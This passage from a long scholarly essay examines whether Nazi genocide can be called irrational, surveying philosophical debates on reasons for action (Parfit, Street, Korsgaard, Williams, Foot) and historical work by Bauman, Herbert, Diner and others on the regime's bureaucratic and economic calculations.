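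The Nuremberg Laws also seem arbitrary, since one grandparent's congregation could decide a person's legal race. The Nazi could reply that every law has to draw a line somewhere, and that the line can be arbitrary even when the reasons for having one are not, as with a voting age of 18. He might say that he really cares about the German community, with its language and history. This reply fails because most German Jews spoke German and shared that history, and many had fought for Germany. He would have to fall back on descent, or on simply not wanting them there.

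So far Parfit has the stronger argument. But he also wrote that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". On that view, the Nazi could escape the charge of arbitrariness by ceasing to care about Germans as well. Parfit mentioned the stronger claim that rationality requires everyone to care about the needs of others, but deliberately left it open. His examples therefore count against limiting concern to an arbitrary group, but much less against having no concern for others.

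The philosopher Sharon Street argued in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, that even the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference need not be irrational, and that he only looks so because we have not imagined him in enough detail. If his indifference ends when Tuesday begins, his Monday and Tuesday selves are in conflict, almost like two people. If it lasts through Tuesday, he resembles a monk who has learned to be detached from the pain of hot coals. This second version, whom Street named Indy, feels the pain on Tuesdays but is not troubled by it, so it is no longer obvious that he is choosing badly.

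Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy is the wrong example. If someone locked him in a dungeon, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. His preference may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on the day itself. Chappell tests this by imagining a machine that can give Indy either intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he minds it fully, or moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

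Chappell's version is the fairer test, and most people will share his verdict on it. Whether that verdict carries over to murder is much less clear, because the man who schedules agony for Tuesday will suffer it himself and wish he had chosen otherwise, while a murderer makes others suffer over their objections and may never regret anything.

Gibbard described such a murderer, whom others call the ideally coherent Caligula, after the Roman emperor. This Caligula knows all the facts, has no conflicting attitudes, and aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people. According to the philosopher Walden, Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to certain duties, while Street thinks that practical reasoning as such commits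 people to hardly anything.

Many philosophers take this result as a refutation of Street's view. She can soften the result by pointing out that real people value many things besides cruelty, so a real torturer would usually have reasons of his own to stop. The rest of us would also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up. Her opponents can say that Caligula has overlooked something, which she cannot, but they then have to explain what it is. The most direct answer comes from Parfit (2001), who argued in *Rationality and Reasons* that facts about what is worth achieving give us reasons both to want things and to do them, whatever we already want. On this view the victims' agony is itself a reason to stop, and Caligula fails to respond to it.

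Parfit thought that nobody could explain the idea of a reason in simpler terms. That may be correct, but it leaves him with little to say to someone who looks at the same agony and sees no reason. It also makes it questionable to call Caligula's failure "irrational". Korsgaard discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a driver who does not believe that the danger to a pedestrian is a reason to turn the wheel. The driver is terribly wrong about what matters, but given what he believes, he may not be reasoning badly when he drives on.

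### Quinn, Foot and the authority of practical reason

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, approached the question from the importance that people attach to being rational. His argument has roughly this form.

1. People give practical reason the last word about what to do, so showing that an act is contrary to reason is supposed to settle the matter.
2. If practical reason were only skill in serving one's ends, a murderer who planned well would meet its standard, while one who let his victims escape through carelessness would fall short of it.
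3. A faculty so indifferent to shameful ends would not deserve the last word.
4. Practical reason must therefore judge ends as well, or lose the authority that people give it.

Quinn wanted to keep reason's authority and drop the purely instrumental theory. The obvious Humean reply is to do the opposite. On this view, means-end reasoning is like literacy, which is useful for nearly everything, including blackmail, and using it for blackmail does not make someone less literate. The Humean can conclude that people have given the word "rational" more respect than it deserves. Quinn's argument shows that this respect is incompatible with the instrumental theory, but it does not stop a Humean from giving up the respect.

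Quinn had a separate argument about what a desire can justify. He imagined a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he has no wish to hear music or news and expects no pleasure or relief. Quinn thought this urge would give the man no reason to turn on a radio, because a desire helps to justify an act only if the person sees something good in what he wants. If a Nazi does not explain why a Europe without Jews would be good, his wish resembles the urge about radios. If he does explain, he has to defend his explanation, and Putnam's criticisms apply again. His best reply is probably that he would enjoy living in such a Europe. His enjoyment is a real good, though a grotesquely small one compared with so many deaths, but calling it too small already assumes that the deaths should matter to him.

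The British philosopher Philippa Foot changed her mind on this question. In 1972 she wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". By the time she published *Natural Goodness* (2001), she credited Quinn with showing her that she had been wrong to take a theory of rationality as given and then ask whether morality could satisfy it. She now thought that no theory of practical rationality could be correct if it allowed shameful conduct to be fully rational.

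Foot based part of her case on a comparison with prudence. Many people would call a man foolish if he ruined his health for a trivial pleasure, even if he did not care about his future. If reason can require him to care about his future when he has no present desire to, Foot saw no ground for denying that it can also require him to care about other people. A thoroughgoing Humean will deny both requirements, but anyone who accepts only the first needs to explain the difference.

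Foot also tried to explain what grounds these requirements. We judge living things by what their kind needs to live well. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt has something wrong with it. Human beings depend on being able to trust and help one another, so a person who sees no reason to keep promises or to spare the innocent has a defect in his will, even if he plans superbly.

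Human groups have often prospered by attacking outsiders, so if the standard is what people characteristically do, a Nazi could cite a good deal of history in his favour. Foot would answer that she meant what human beings need for a good life, and that a good life is more than survival or conquest. She discussed letters by people whom the Nazis were about to execute for resisting. In one sense they gave up their happiness, but she thought they would not have considered a life of going along with the regime happy either. The letters show how closely decent people can tie their happiness to acting well, but not that an indecent person is wrong about his own happiness. He could also agree that he is a defective human being and not mind.

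### Harman, Williams and the language of condemnation

Even if all of these arguments fail, the Nazi may still be open to serious condemnation. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that ordinary language points to a different kind. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he observed that it sounds odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, because the sentence seems too weak. He found nothing odd in saying that Hitler was evil, or that what Hitler did should never have happened.

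Harman's explanation depends on what he called inner judgements, such as "he ought not to have done it" and "it was wrong of him". He thought that these imply that the person had a reason to act otherwise and that moral considerations could have moved him, while "evil" implies neither. We hesitate to make inner judgements about Hitler because he seems to have been beyond the reach of moral considerations. Harman thought the size of the crime could not be the whole explanation, since he found the same words less strange when applied to Stalin, who also had enormous numbers of people killed.

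Harman's linguistic evidence is too thin to support his view. A sentence can sound too weak and still be true, as in "The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 was inconvenient for the residents." Many people find "It was monstrously wrong of Hitler" acceptable, which suggests that "It was wrong of Hitler" is only an understatement. Harman also assumed a lot about Hitler. If Hitler believed in the conspiracy and thought he was defending his people, he may have shared some ordinary moral principles and misapplied them, and Harman's theory would then allow inner judgements about him.

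An invented case avoids this doubt about Hitler. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes asking students whether it would be wrong for Martians who land on Earth to harm people, if no human weapon could hurt the Martians, they cared nothing for human beings and they had no reason at all to spare them. Some students answer that it would not. Others will surely object to this description, because they think the harm to human beings would itself be a reason. The case is therefore more useful for finding out which theory of reasons people hold than for showing which theory is right.

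The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for that part of Harman's position. He held that all reasons for action are internal, meaning that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what he already cares about could motivate him to do it. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response among the things a person cares about, as well as desires. He also corrected for mistakes of fact. The example of the gin and tonic made with petrol is his, and he thought the man had no reason to drink it.

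His argument can be put in four steps.

1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason.
2. He can do so only if believing it could motivate him.
3. Deliberation can give him a new motive only by starting from motives that he already has.
4. A consideration is therefore a reason for him only if sound deliberation could lead to it from his existing motives.

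In *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, Cohon summarises Williams's intended conclusion as the claim that nobody has a reason to do what would not satisfy his desires. The claim to attack is the one about deliberation, which Korsgaard argued Williams had no right to assume. If pure reasoning could produce a motive in any rational person, then every rational person could reach moral reasons whatever motives he began with, and anyone who failed to would be at fault. Williams's argument does not rule this out, but someone still has to produce the reasoning, and Hare's and Korsgaard's attempts show how difficult that is.

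Parfit would object earlier in the argument, because he separates the reasons that justify an act from those that explain it. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, that belief may explain your jump into the canal, but nothing justifies it. A justifying reason counts in favour of an act whether or not it could ever move you. Williams doubted that talk of such reasons added anything. If we tell a man that he has a reason that no amount of good thinking could make him see, it is hard to say how this differs from telling him that we very much want him to act differently.

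In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly and sees no reason to be nicer to her. We can call him ungrateful, selfish, sexist or brutal, and all of it may be true. But if nothing he cares about supports changing, we may not be able to say that he has a reason to change. The Nazi is a far worse case of the same kind. Williams also explained that blame often works even on people who seem indifferent, because most of them want the respect of people they respect, so blame can give them a reason they did not have before. But a committed Nazi may want respect only from other Nazis, who do not blame him.

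### What each position concedes

The disagreement comes from four claims that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls the second claim moral rationalism.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| It was wrong of the Nazi to kill | Harman |
| If an act is wrong, there is a reason for the person not to do it | Williams |
| A person has a reason only if sound deliberation from what he cares about could lead him to it | Parfit, Quinn, Foot |
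| No such deliberation could lead this Nazi to stop | Korsgaard |

On their view, Harman and Williams cannot accuse the Nazi of ignoring reasons of his own, as many people want to do. They can still judge him as harshly as anyone else does and hold that others should have fought him. Harman agrees with Korsgaard that saying "it was wrong of him" implies that the man had a reason to act otherwise, so Harman does not say it of a man like this.

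Parfit, Quinn and Foot can still accuse the Nazi of irrationality, but they have to grant that he might pass every test of consistency and never be moved by the accusation. Foot's later view is compatible with her earlier remark about villainy and inconsistency, because she came to think that a person can be irrational without being inconsistent. Parfit was also less sure than his conclusions suggest. In *Rationality and Reasons*, which he wrote partly for his friend Ingmar Persson, who disagreed with him about reasons, he admitted that he did not yet have good answers to some of Persson's arguments.

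Hare's test is the most precise but also the easiest to escape, because it doesn't apply to a man who makes no moral judgements. Street can openly accept that her view allows for a coherent Caligula, but she must also accept that our horror at him reflects what we value and would give him no reason to stop.

Korsgaard has the most at stake because she agrees with Street that nothing has value apart from the valuing that people and other creatures do. She therefore cannot appeal to Parfit's claim that agony matters whatever anyone thinks of it. If her argument from one's own humanity to everyone else's fails, she must accept Street's conclusion about Caligula.

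## Whether the killing was a rational means to the regime's ends

Several writers have argued that the Nazi state resembled Gibbard's imaginary coherent Caligula in that its officials organised mass murder as competently as officials elsewhere manage roads and pensions. If they are right, the genocide is a real example of well-chosen means to a monstrous end. Others doubt that it made sense even on the regime's own terms, because they think it wasted so much, especially labour.

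### Reason as an instrument

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), written in exile in the United States, Horkheimer and Adorno asked why humanity was sinking into "a new kind of barbarism" instead of becoming more humane. In a passage that Lehto quotes in *Reason and Madness in the Holocaust*, they called reason "the organ of calculation" and described it as neutral about ends. Russell defined reason in much the same way ten years later and saw no harm in it, but Horkheimer and Adorno thought the definition described a disaster. Enlightenment thinkers had hoped to free people from fear by explaining and controlling nature, but governments and businesses had learned to control people by the same methods.

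Arab Center Washington DC's *Modernity and the Mechanisms of Moral Neutralisation* traces the Nazi crimes to the separation of science from morality, which made ethics look like a matter of emotion. An engineer who did not want to design a crematorium for a death camp could then say only that he felt bad about it, and his feelings had no place in an engineering report.

The Marxist philosopher Alex Callinicos (2001) argues in *Plumbing the Depths* that Horkheimer and Adorno reduced the Holocaust to a symptom of a more general disorder. The criticism is fair because Britain and the United States also had large bureaucracies and scientists who kept values out of their work. A tendency common to all industrial countries cannot explain why Germany murdered the Jews and those two countries did not.

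### Bauman on how offices produce murder

In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, the Polish-born sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) gave a more detailed account of how an administration could do this. He accepted the view of many historians that Hitler wanted Germany rid of Jews but did not at first specify how. Officials tried one method after another. They pressed Jews to emigrate, but other countries admitted too few. They planned a reservation around Nisko, in occupied Poland, but the German administrators of Poland did not want it. Eichmann spent a year on a scheme to ship the Jews to the French colony of Madagascar, which would have required many ships to cross seas that the British navy controlled. Meanwhile, each German conquest brought more Jews under German rule.

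In the introductory chapter *Sociology after the Holocaust*, Bauman concludes that officials arrived at murder through routine procedures such as "means-ends calculus" and "budget balancing", and claims that the Holocaust never conflicted with the principles of rationality. He considers modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition for the Holocaust, and does not claim that bureaucracy inevitably leads to genocide.

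Bauman assumed that most of the people involved were psychologically normal and disliked killing, and he explained their participation partly by the division of labour. He quotes the historian Raul Hilberg, who pointed out that most participants never fired a rifle at a child or poured gas into a chamber. They wrote memoranda, drew blueprints and talked on the telephone. A railway clerk could schedule a train to a death camp in the same way as a holiday excursion.

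Distance from the victims also mattered. Bauman borrowed the philosopher John Lachs's idea of mediated action, in which one person acts on behalf of another. Neither feels that the act is his own, because the man who gives the order never experiences it and the man who carries it out regards it as somebody else's.

Officials also substituted technical responsibility for moral responsibility, judging themselves by whether they did their own task well and obeyed their superiors, and leaving the purpose of the work to those above them. In June 1942 an SS technician named Willy Just wrote a careful, practical memorandum that dealt only with how to improve the vans in which the SS gassed people. He reported that three vans had "processed" 97,000 since December without any mechanical defect. He then recommended a shorter cargo space, better protection for the lamps and a drain in the floor for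 easier cleaning.

Bauman's evidence supports a more modest claim than he makes. He mentions that in 1942, with the deportations already under way, officials were still issuing decrees that banned German Jews from keeping pets or using "Aryan" barbers. He explains that officials whose job was to make rules about Jews went on making them. That is probably true, but producing useless rules is a common way for an organisation to fall short of rationality. The search for a method also looks rational only if its goal is taken as fixed. Leaving the Jews alone would have been cheaper than any of the schemes, and a budget calculation could have excluded that option only if someone had already decided that the Jews must go.

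Yaki Menschenfreund (2010), in *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, accuses radical thinkers of being too eager to present the genocide as a by-product of Western rationality. This criticism could apply to Bauman's claim that the idea of the genocide came from bureaucratic culture. His claim that nothing in the rules of instrumental rationality could have stopped the genocide is more defensible, and it agrees with what the axioms of rational choice imply.

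### The savings and the killing rate

The regime's officials did calculate. In 1945 American soldiers found a statistical register of the killings in a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim, a castle in Austria where the regime had gassed patients under the "euthanasia" programme. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register*, it recorded 35,224 people as "disinfected" in 1940. The count had reached 70,273 when the gassings ended in August 1941.

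The statisticians then worked out how much money the murders had saved. They assumed that each patient would have cost 3.50 Reichsmarks a day and lived another ten years. With a year of 360 days, the sum was

70,273 × 3.50 × 360 × 10 = 885,439,800 Reichsmarks.

They also calculated the savings in potatoes, meat, eggs and other foods.

The multiplication is correct, but it overstates the savings. An asylum that loses a tenth of its patients still has to heat the building and pay most of its staff, so it saves much less than the average cost per patient. Many patients also worked in asylum kitchens, laundries and farms. Even on the statisticians' own assumptions, the annual saving of about 88.5 million marks was only about a tenth of one percent of what Germany was then spending on its armed forces. The statisticians compiled the figures when most of the patients were already dead, so the total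 cannot have guided the original decision and looks more like an economic justification made afterwards.

The figures for Operation Reinhard, the campaign to murder the Jews of German-occupied Poland, are better evidence of competence. In *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematician Lewi Stone estimated the rate of killing from records of about 500 rail transports from some 400 Jewish communities, which the historian Yitzhak Arad had published in 1987, along with other surviving data. He found that the perpetrators murdered more than 1.47 million Jews, more than a quarter of all those killed during the war, in about 100 days from late July 1942. That is roughly 14,700 a day. In an article for The Conversation, also titled *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone describes how the organisers emptied one area after another, and the rate fell only when hardly any Jews remained there to kill.

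If the aim was to kill as many people as possible in a short time, these officials were very effective, but they may not have needed an industrial state to do it. Stone compares their rate with that of the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 8,000 people a day over a similar period. Rwanda was a much smaller country, and many of the killers used machetes. However, local officials there helped organise the killing, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the importance of factories and railways than against the importance of administration.

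### Officials who competed to please

Bauman's officials mostly obey, but the economists Albert Breton and Wintrobe (1986), in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, described something closer to a market. In their model, superiors let parts of the bureaucracy compete instead of giving detailed orders to passive subordinates. Subordinates offer "informal services", such as initiative and extra effort, in return for "informal payments", such as promotion or a larger budget. Nobody can enforce such a bargain in court, so it depends on trust. According to *Vertical and Horizontal Trust Networks in Bureaucracies*, such an organisation serves its superiors well when they and their subordinates trust each other.

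An invented example shows why this could be so effective. Two officials want the same promotion, which is worth 100 units to each of them. Their superior will give it to whoever deports more Jews, and extra zeal takes 10 units of effort.

| | The other official coasts | The other official is zealous |
|---|---|---|
| He coasts | 50 | 0 |
| He is zealous | 90 | 40 |

The numbers are the first official's expected gains. If both coast or both are zealous, each has an even chance of promotion. Zeal gains him more whether the other man coasts (90 against 50) or is zealous (40 against 0), and the same is true for the other man, so both will be zealous. They would be better off if both coasted (50 each instead of 40), but they would have to trust each other to do so. This can happen even if neither hates Jews or has been ordered to kill anyone.

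This also weakens the excuse that an official was only following orders, because an official who competes for a reward is choosing to do more than he has to. Eichmann earned his first recognition by speeding up the forced emigration of Austria's Jews, though historians still dispute how far he was a careerist and how far a believer. *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004) adds more cases but describes its own evidence as partly anecdotal. A fanatic and a careerist may behave alike when murder is rewarded, so an official's zealous work does not show which he was.

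The regime's rival agencies, with their overlapping powers, are hard to reconcile with Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which each official has a defined task. In Breton and Wintrobe's economic model, such overlap can be useful because it creates competition, as a second baker does in a town. But bakers have to cover their own costs, whereas SS officials competing for Himmler's approval could leave the army or the arms factories to bear the losses.

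### Shooting and hunger

Much of the killing was done at close range by men who could see their victims. German forces and their helpers shot many of them at the edges of pits near the victims' own towns. *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims*, a study of remains from the death camp at Sobibór, notes that the perpetrators killed many thousands more on the spot when they cleared the ghettos for Operation Reinhard.

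Callinicos reports the political theorist Norman Geras's objection that accounts like Bauman's leave out the cruelty and elation that many witnesses described. Some killers enjoyed their power over helpless people, and no theory of bureaucracy explains that. Bauman could answer that organisers tried to screen out men who killed for pleasure because they were harder to control, and that discipline can work on men who shoot their victims at close range as well as on men at desks. His argument about discipline therefore still holds, though his argument about distance from the victims applies to only some of the killers.

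Killing at close range could still be calculated. In Lithuania, German units and local helpers killed 10,000 to 12,000 people in June and July 1941, mostly Jewish men and communists. In August they extended the massacres to nearly all rural Jews and many in the towns, and at least 120,000 Jews eventually died. They temporarily spared 45,000 to 50,000 other Jews to work in the war industry. The historian Christoph Dieckmann, cited by Callinicos, attributes the escalation partly to food shortages. The war was going more slowly than the army had expected, and the occupiers decided to feed only the people whose labour they wanted.

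Other officials used hunger to kill. Hans Frank, who governed central Poland, wrote in his diary that he and his colleagues were sentencing 1.2 million Jews to die of hunger, which he thought "should be noted only marginally" (quoted in *Remembering Dr Mark/Meir Dvorjetski*). For the occupied Soviet Union, Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry, drew up what historians call the Hunger Plan. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* explains that its purpose was to secure food for the German army. The planners predicted that 30 million Soviet citizens would die as a result, according to Callinicos.

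### The planners' arithmetic

The German researchers Götz Aly and Susanne Heim made the boldest claim about such plans in a 1991 book. They argued that economists, agronomists and population experts working for the occupation saw mass murder as a form of economic rationalisation and helped to bring it about. Many of these experts were ambitious young academics who thought Poland was poor because too many people lived on the land. They expected that removing the Jews, who made up much of the population of small towns and ran many small workshops and shops, would open places for Poles from the countryside and allow larger, more modern businesses to take over.

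The reasoning rests on output per person. If a region produces 100 units of goods for 10 people, each has 10 on average. If the regime kills 2 of them and output stays at 100, the average for the remaining 8 rises to 12.5, though this calculation gives no weight to the 2 who were killed. But output will fall if the 2 were a tailor and a carpenter whom nobody can replace. If it falls to 75, the survivors have about 9.4 each, less than before.

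In *Rationalization and Method*, the historian Dan Diner (1994) criticised Aly and Heim for giving the genocide a single cause and overlooking the primacy of racist and political motives. He also thought they diminished the Holocaust's uniqueness by stressing how the experts' careers and ideas continued from before it to after it. This second objection is weaker, since an explanation can be correct even if it makes an event look less exceptional.

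The geography of the deportations strongly supports Diner's main criticism. Overpopulation in the Polish countryside cannot explain why the regime deported the Jews of the Netherlands or Norway, or why, in July 1944, with its armies in retreat, it shipped about 1,700 Jews from the Greek island of Rhodes and sent them on to Auschwitz. The experts also counted millions of Polish peasants as surplus, yet the regime killed a far larger share of Poland's Jews than of the country's other inhabitants.

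Aly later placed more weight on a chain of resettlements. Himmler wanted to move ethnic Germans into the conquered lands, so officials expelled Poles and Jews to make room for them, and the administrators who had to take the expelled Jews were left with more and more destitute people. Callinicos describes how officials came to see murder as the way out of this "managerial nightmare". They also used typhus, which spreads easily in crowded and unhygienic places, as a pretext. *Before thalidomide*, an article on a German doctor who worked in the Białystok district, describes fear of the disease as an excuse for violence there.

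Calling this rational problem-solving is misleading unless one adds that the Germans had created the problem. Ghettos were overcrowded because Germans had forced Jews into them, and their inhabitants starved because Germans withheld food. Diner (2000), in *Historical Experience and Cognition*, traces the killing to conditions that the Nazis had established for antisemitic reasons. The experts may have influenced when and how people died, but the problem they were working on was a result of Nazi ideology.

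### Killing workers during a labour shortage

In *Labour and Extermination* (1993), the German historian Ulrich Herbert argues that ideology took priority over economic interest. If economic interest had governed the murders, he reasons, we would expect the regime to have stopped killing people when it needed them to work.

By the end of 1941 Germany badly needed workers, because millions of its men were in the army. It had captured more than 3 million Soviet soldiers, and that autumn Hitler had agreed to put them to work in Germany, but by then most were dying or too weak to work. About 2 million of them were dead by February 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease, though the Germans shot many.

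In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the civilian ruler of the occupied Baltic region, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all the Jews there killed regardless of economic interests. The army needed skilled men in its workshops. The ministry replied in December that he should in principle disregard such interests. In September 1942 the army's commander in central Poland, Curt von Gienanth, reported that 300,000 of the million or so industrial workers there were Jews, a third of them skilled. He asked to keep them until he could train replacements, and soon lost his post. Himmler agreed to hold some of the workers in camps for the time being, but wrote that they too would one day disappear, in accordance with Hitler's wish. In February 1943, weeks after the German defeat at Stalingrad, police in Berlin arrested Jewish arms workers at their factories, and the SS sent thousands of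 them to Auschwitz.

Callinicos quotes Herbert's conclusion that racism was "the fixed point of the whole system". He also cites Hilberg's judgement that the regime's gains far outweighed its expenses while it was robbing Jews of their property and isolating them, but that receipts no longer balanced losses in the killing phase.

The Dieckmann figures for Lithuania show that the needs of the war economy still influenced policy, since the occupiers kept tens of thousands of workers alive for a time. In 1944 the SS even brought Hungarian Jews from Auschwitz into Germany to build aircraft factories. But the SS usually gave prisoners too little food to work well, and many soon died. A slave-owner who cared only about profit would have fed them better. Alan Beyerchen (1997), in *Rational Means and Irrational Ends*, suggests that the regime subordinated slavery to racism, which lowered the value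 of slave labour for non-economic reasons.

Herbert also answered the argument from the planners' memoranda. The full title of *Racism and rational calculation* (Herbert, 1994) describes "utilitarian" arguments as strategies of legitimation. An official who already wanted the Jews gone could write that they were unproductive or spread disease, because such reasons sounded respectable to colleagues. If these reasons had been the real motive, Jews to whom they did not apply should have been spared. Gienanth's skilled workers were productive, but they got only a delay.

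### Whether the trains cost Germany battles

The historian Yaron Pasher goes further in *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht* (2014), arguing that the deportations damaged the army directly by taking trains it needed. He matches waves of deportations to military crises, including the battle for Moscow in 1941, Stalingrad in 1942 and Normandy in 1944. If he is right, the regime reduced its own chances of survival in order to carry out the killing.

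Reviewers have doubted that the deportations used enough rail capacity to matter much, and the totals support this doubt. A common estimate is about 2,000 deportation trains during the war. Spread over the three years from autumn 1941, that is fewer than two a day, while the German railways ran more than 20,000 trains a day. Even two trains could matter a great deal on a single overloaded line, which a national average would not show. But to show that the deportations decided a battle, one would have to identify supplies that failed to arrive and establish that a train used for deportations could have delivered them. Snow, damaged track and a lack of working locomotives also held up supplies to the Eastern Front.

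The army could also defend its share of the trains. The railways suspended most deportation trains in Poland for more than two weeks in the summer of 1942, to make room for a German offensive, and again for about a month that winter, during the battle of Stalingrad. In January 1943 Himmler had to write to the transport ministry pleading for more trains. The evidence that the regime put murder ahead of the war effort is therefore considerably stronger in its killing of workers than in its use of trains.

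### Diner's "counterrationality"

The regime's victims had the most urgent reason to understand its priorities. In the ghettos the Germans set up Jewish councils, which had to carry out German orders and distribute food, housing and work. Many council leaders reasoned that Germany was fighting for survival and needed goods, and that no government in that position would kill the people who supplied them. Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the council in Łódź, turned the ghetto into a large producer of uniforms and other supplies. When the Germans demanded people for deportation, he and other leaders handed over those who could not work, hoping to save those who could.

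Diner (1992), in *Historical understanding and counterrationality*, starts from the perspective of the Jewish councils, which tried and failed to work out the logic of the Nazis' behaviour. The councils made the assumption people normally use to predict what others will do, that even a ruthless enemy seeks its own advantage and wants to survive. The Nazis killed useful workers anyway. Diner calls this "counterrational" because it turned the victims' rational assumptions against them, so that a council that organised its ghetto better also gave more help to the people who planned to destroy it.

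Bauman describes the same trap from the perpetrators' side. They arranged matters so that each sensible choice their victims made, such as giving up a few people to save many, served the perpetrators' plan. According to The New York Review of Books, Hilberg thought that centuries of persecution had taught Jewish communities to survive by complying and pleading for milder treatment, a strategy that failed against an enemy unlike any they had known.

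The leaders in Łódź were less foolish than this may suggest. Their ghetto was the last large one in Poland, and it lasted until August 1944, when the Soviet army was less than 150 kilometres away. The Germans then sent most of its remaining inhabitants, around 70,000 people, to Auschwitz. If the Soviet advance had continued that summer, people might now remember Rumkowski's strategy as a terrible bargain that saved tens of thousands of lives.

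Diner's term describes an experience of the councils that historians who start from the perpetrators' files can easily miss. It does not settle whether the perpetrators were instrumentally irrational. The councils were right that killing useful workers was a bad way to win a war, but wrong to assume that the regime would decide whether to kill them only by what helped win the war. A chess player who assumes that his opponent wants to win will misread one who mainly wants to capture bishops, but that opponent may still be choosing his moves well for that purpose.

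### A means to victory or a rival to it

Whether the killing of a skilled worker was rational depends on what the regime wanted from it.

| What the regime wanted from the murders | What follows about killing skilled workers |
|---|---|
| Money, food or economic growth | It was usually a bad choice of means |
| Victory, because Jews were supposedly working for the enemy | It could make sense given the belief, but the belief was false and against the evidence |
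| The murders themselves | It gave up some of one end to get more of another |

Better information could have stopped an official who killed workers only because he feared sabotage. If he also wanted to kill them for its own sake, he might have killed even a worker he believed was almost certainly harmless.

Nazi leaders often spoke as if the murders were a means to victory. In October 1943 Himmler told SS generals in Poznań that if the Jews had still been in Germany's cities, they would have worked as secret saboteurs and agitators, returning the country to the conditions of 1916 and 1917. In January 1939 Hitler, who blamed Jews for world wars, had "prophesied" that another one would end in the annihilation of Europe's Jews. If the leaders meant what they said, they were acting on an absurd theory of who their enemies were, and their failure was primarily one of epistemic rationality.

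This cannot be the whole explanation, because the murders continued when they could hardly help Germany to win. Between May and July 1944 the Germans and their Hungarian collaborators deported about 437,000 Jews from Hungary, most of whom the SS murdered on arrival at Auschwitz. In the testament he dictated the day before his suicide, Hitler still told Germans to observe the racial laws strictly and to resist "international Jewry". Himmler, by contrast, had the gassings stopped in the autumn of 1944 and later tried to use surviving Jews to bargain with the Allies. At least by then, he was willing to stop killing Jews in exchange for his own safety.

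A regime that wanted both victory and murder could have used Jewish workers until it had won and killed them afterwards, but this was a better plan than killing them at once only if victory was likely. Suppose that the regime valued the murders at 100, that postponing them was worth 20 to the war effort, and that it could carry them out later only if it won. If w is the probability of victory, postponing was worth 100w + 20 and killing at once was worth 100, so waiting was better only if w was above 0.8. On these assumptions, a regime that wanted the murders for their own sake would have had more reason to hurry as its prospects grew worse.

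The historian Arno Mayer, whose work Callinicos discusses, argued that the Nazis decided to exterminate the Jews because they feared defeat, once the invasion of the Soviet Union had begun to fail. Other historians have criticised this view, and the timing only partly fits it. The German army failed to take Moscow in December 1941, the month the first extermination camp opened. But when Hitler ordered the killing sped up in July 1942, his armies were advancing towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus.

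## Whether the ideology defeated itself

The German army at Stalingrad surrendered early in 1943, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Many people have blamed the defeat on Nazi ideas. If they are right, monstrous ends may tend to come with poor judgement, and people who hold such ends may tend to lose.

### Russell on why fanatics lose

Bertrand Russell argued soon after the war that fanaticism tends to defeat itself, although he also thought that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends. In *Philosophy and Politics*, Russell (1947) rejected the common belief that fanatics win wars because they are so sure of their cause. He thought they fail again and again because they attempt the impossible, are too unscientific to find the right means even to a possible end, and anger the people they want to coerce. As an example of their disregard for science, he wrote that Canadians were looking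 for better breeds of wheat by experiment, while Russians were looking for them by interpreting "the Marxist Scriptures".

The following year he applied the argument to Germany, in an article excerpted in McColl Magazine Daily's *Bertrand Russell explains why leftist tyranny falls* (2025). Russell thought the Germans had made little progress towards an atomic bomb largely because they would not employ physicists who were Jews or opponents of the regime. Their fanaticism had also strengthened resistance in the countries they conquered. He had no doubt that more rational rulers "would have won the war", because they would not have attacked the Soviet Union or encouraged Japan to attack the United States.

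That last remark weakens the hope that better reasoning would have made the Nazis harmless, because Russell was imagining rulers who reasoned better and still fought for a German victory. In another passage of the article, quoted in McMaster University's *Volume 25 Quotations*, he wrote that it is not irrational to hold ultimate values without giving a reason for them. Every argument needs premises, and he thought that in matters of value these come from feeling. His complaint about fanatics was that they handle facts badly.

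Russell supported this by claiming that the more democratic side had won every important war since 1700. The Spanish Civil War is an exception, since Franco defeated an elected government in 1939. Neither side was democratic in the largest campaign of the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union, whose wheat breeding Russell had ridiculed, defeated Germany. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) he added that fanatical hatred of Jews and Moors had ruined Spain. But Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and conquered the Aztec and Inca empires over the next half century. Examples are easy to find on both sides, so it is more useful to look at cases where someone has measured how much Nazi doctrine harmed Germany.

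### The dismissed scientists

The regime used a law of April 7, 1933, to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. Universities dismissed 1,111 researchers in 1933 and 1934, about 15 percent of the total. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) counts 41 mathematics professors among them, or 18.3 percent of all those in Germany. Göttingen, one of the best places in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematics department, while some other departments lost nobody.

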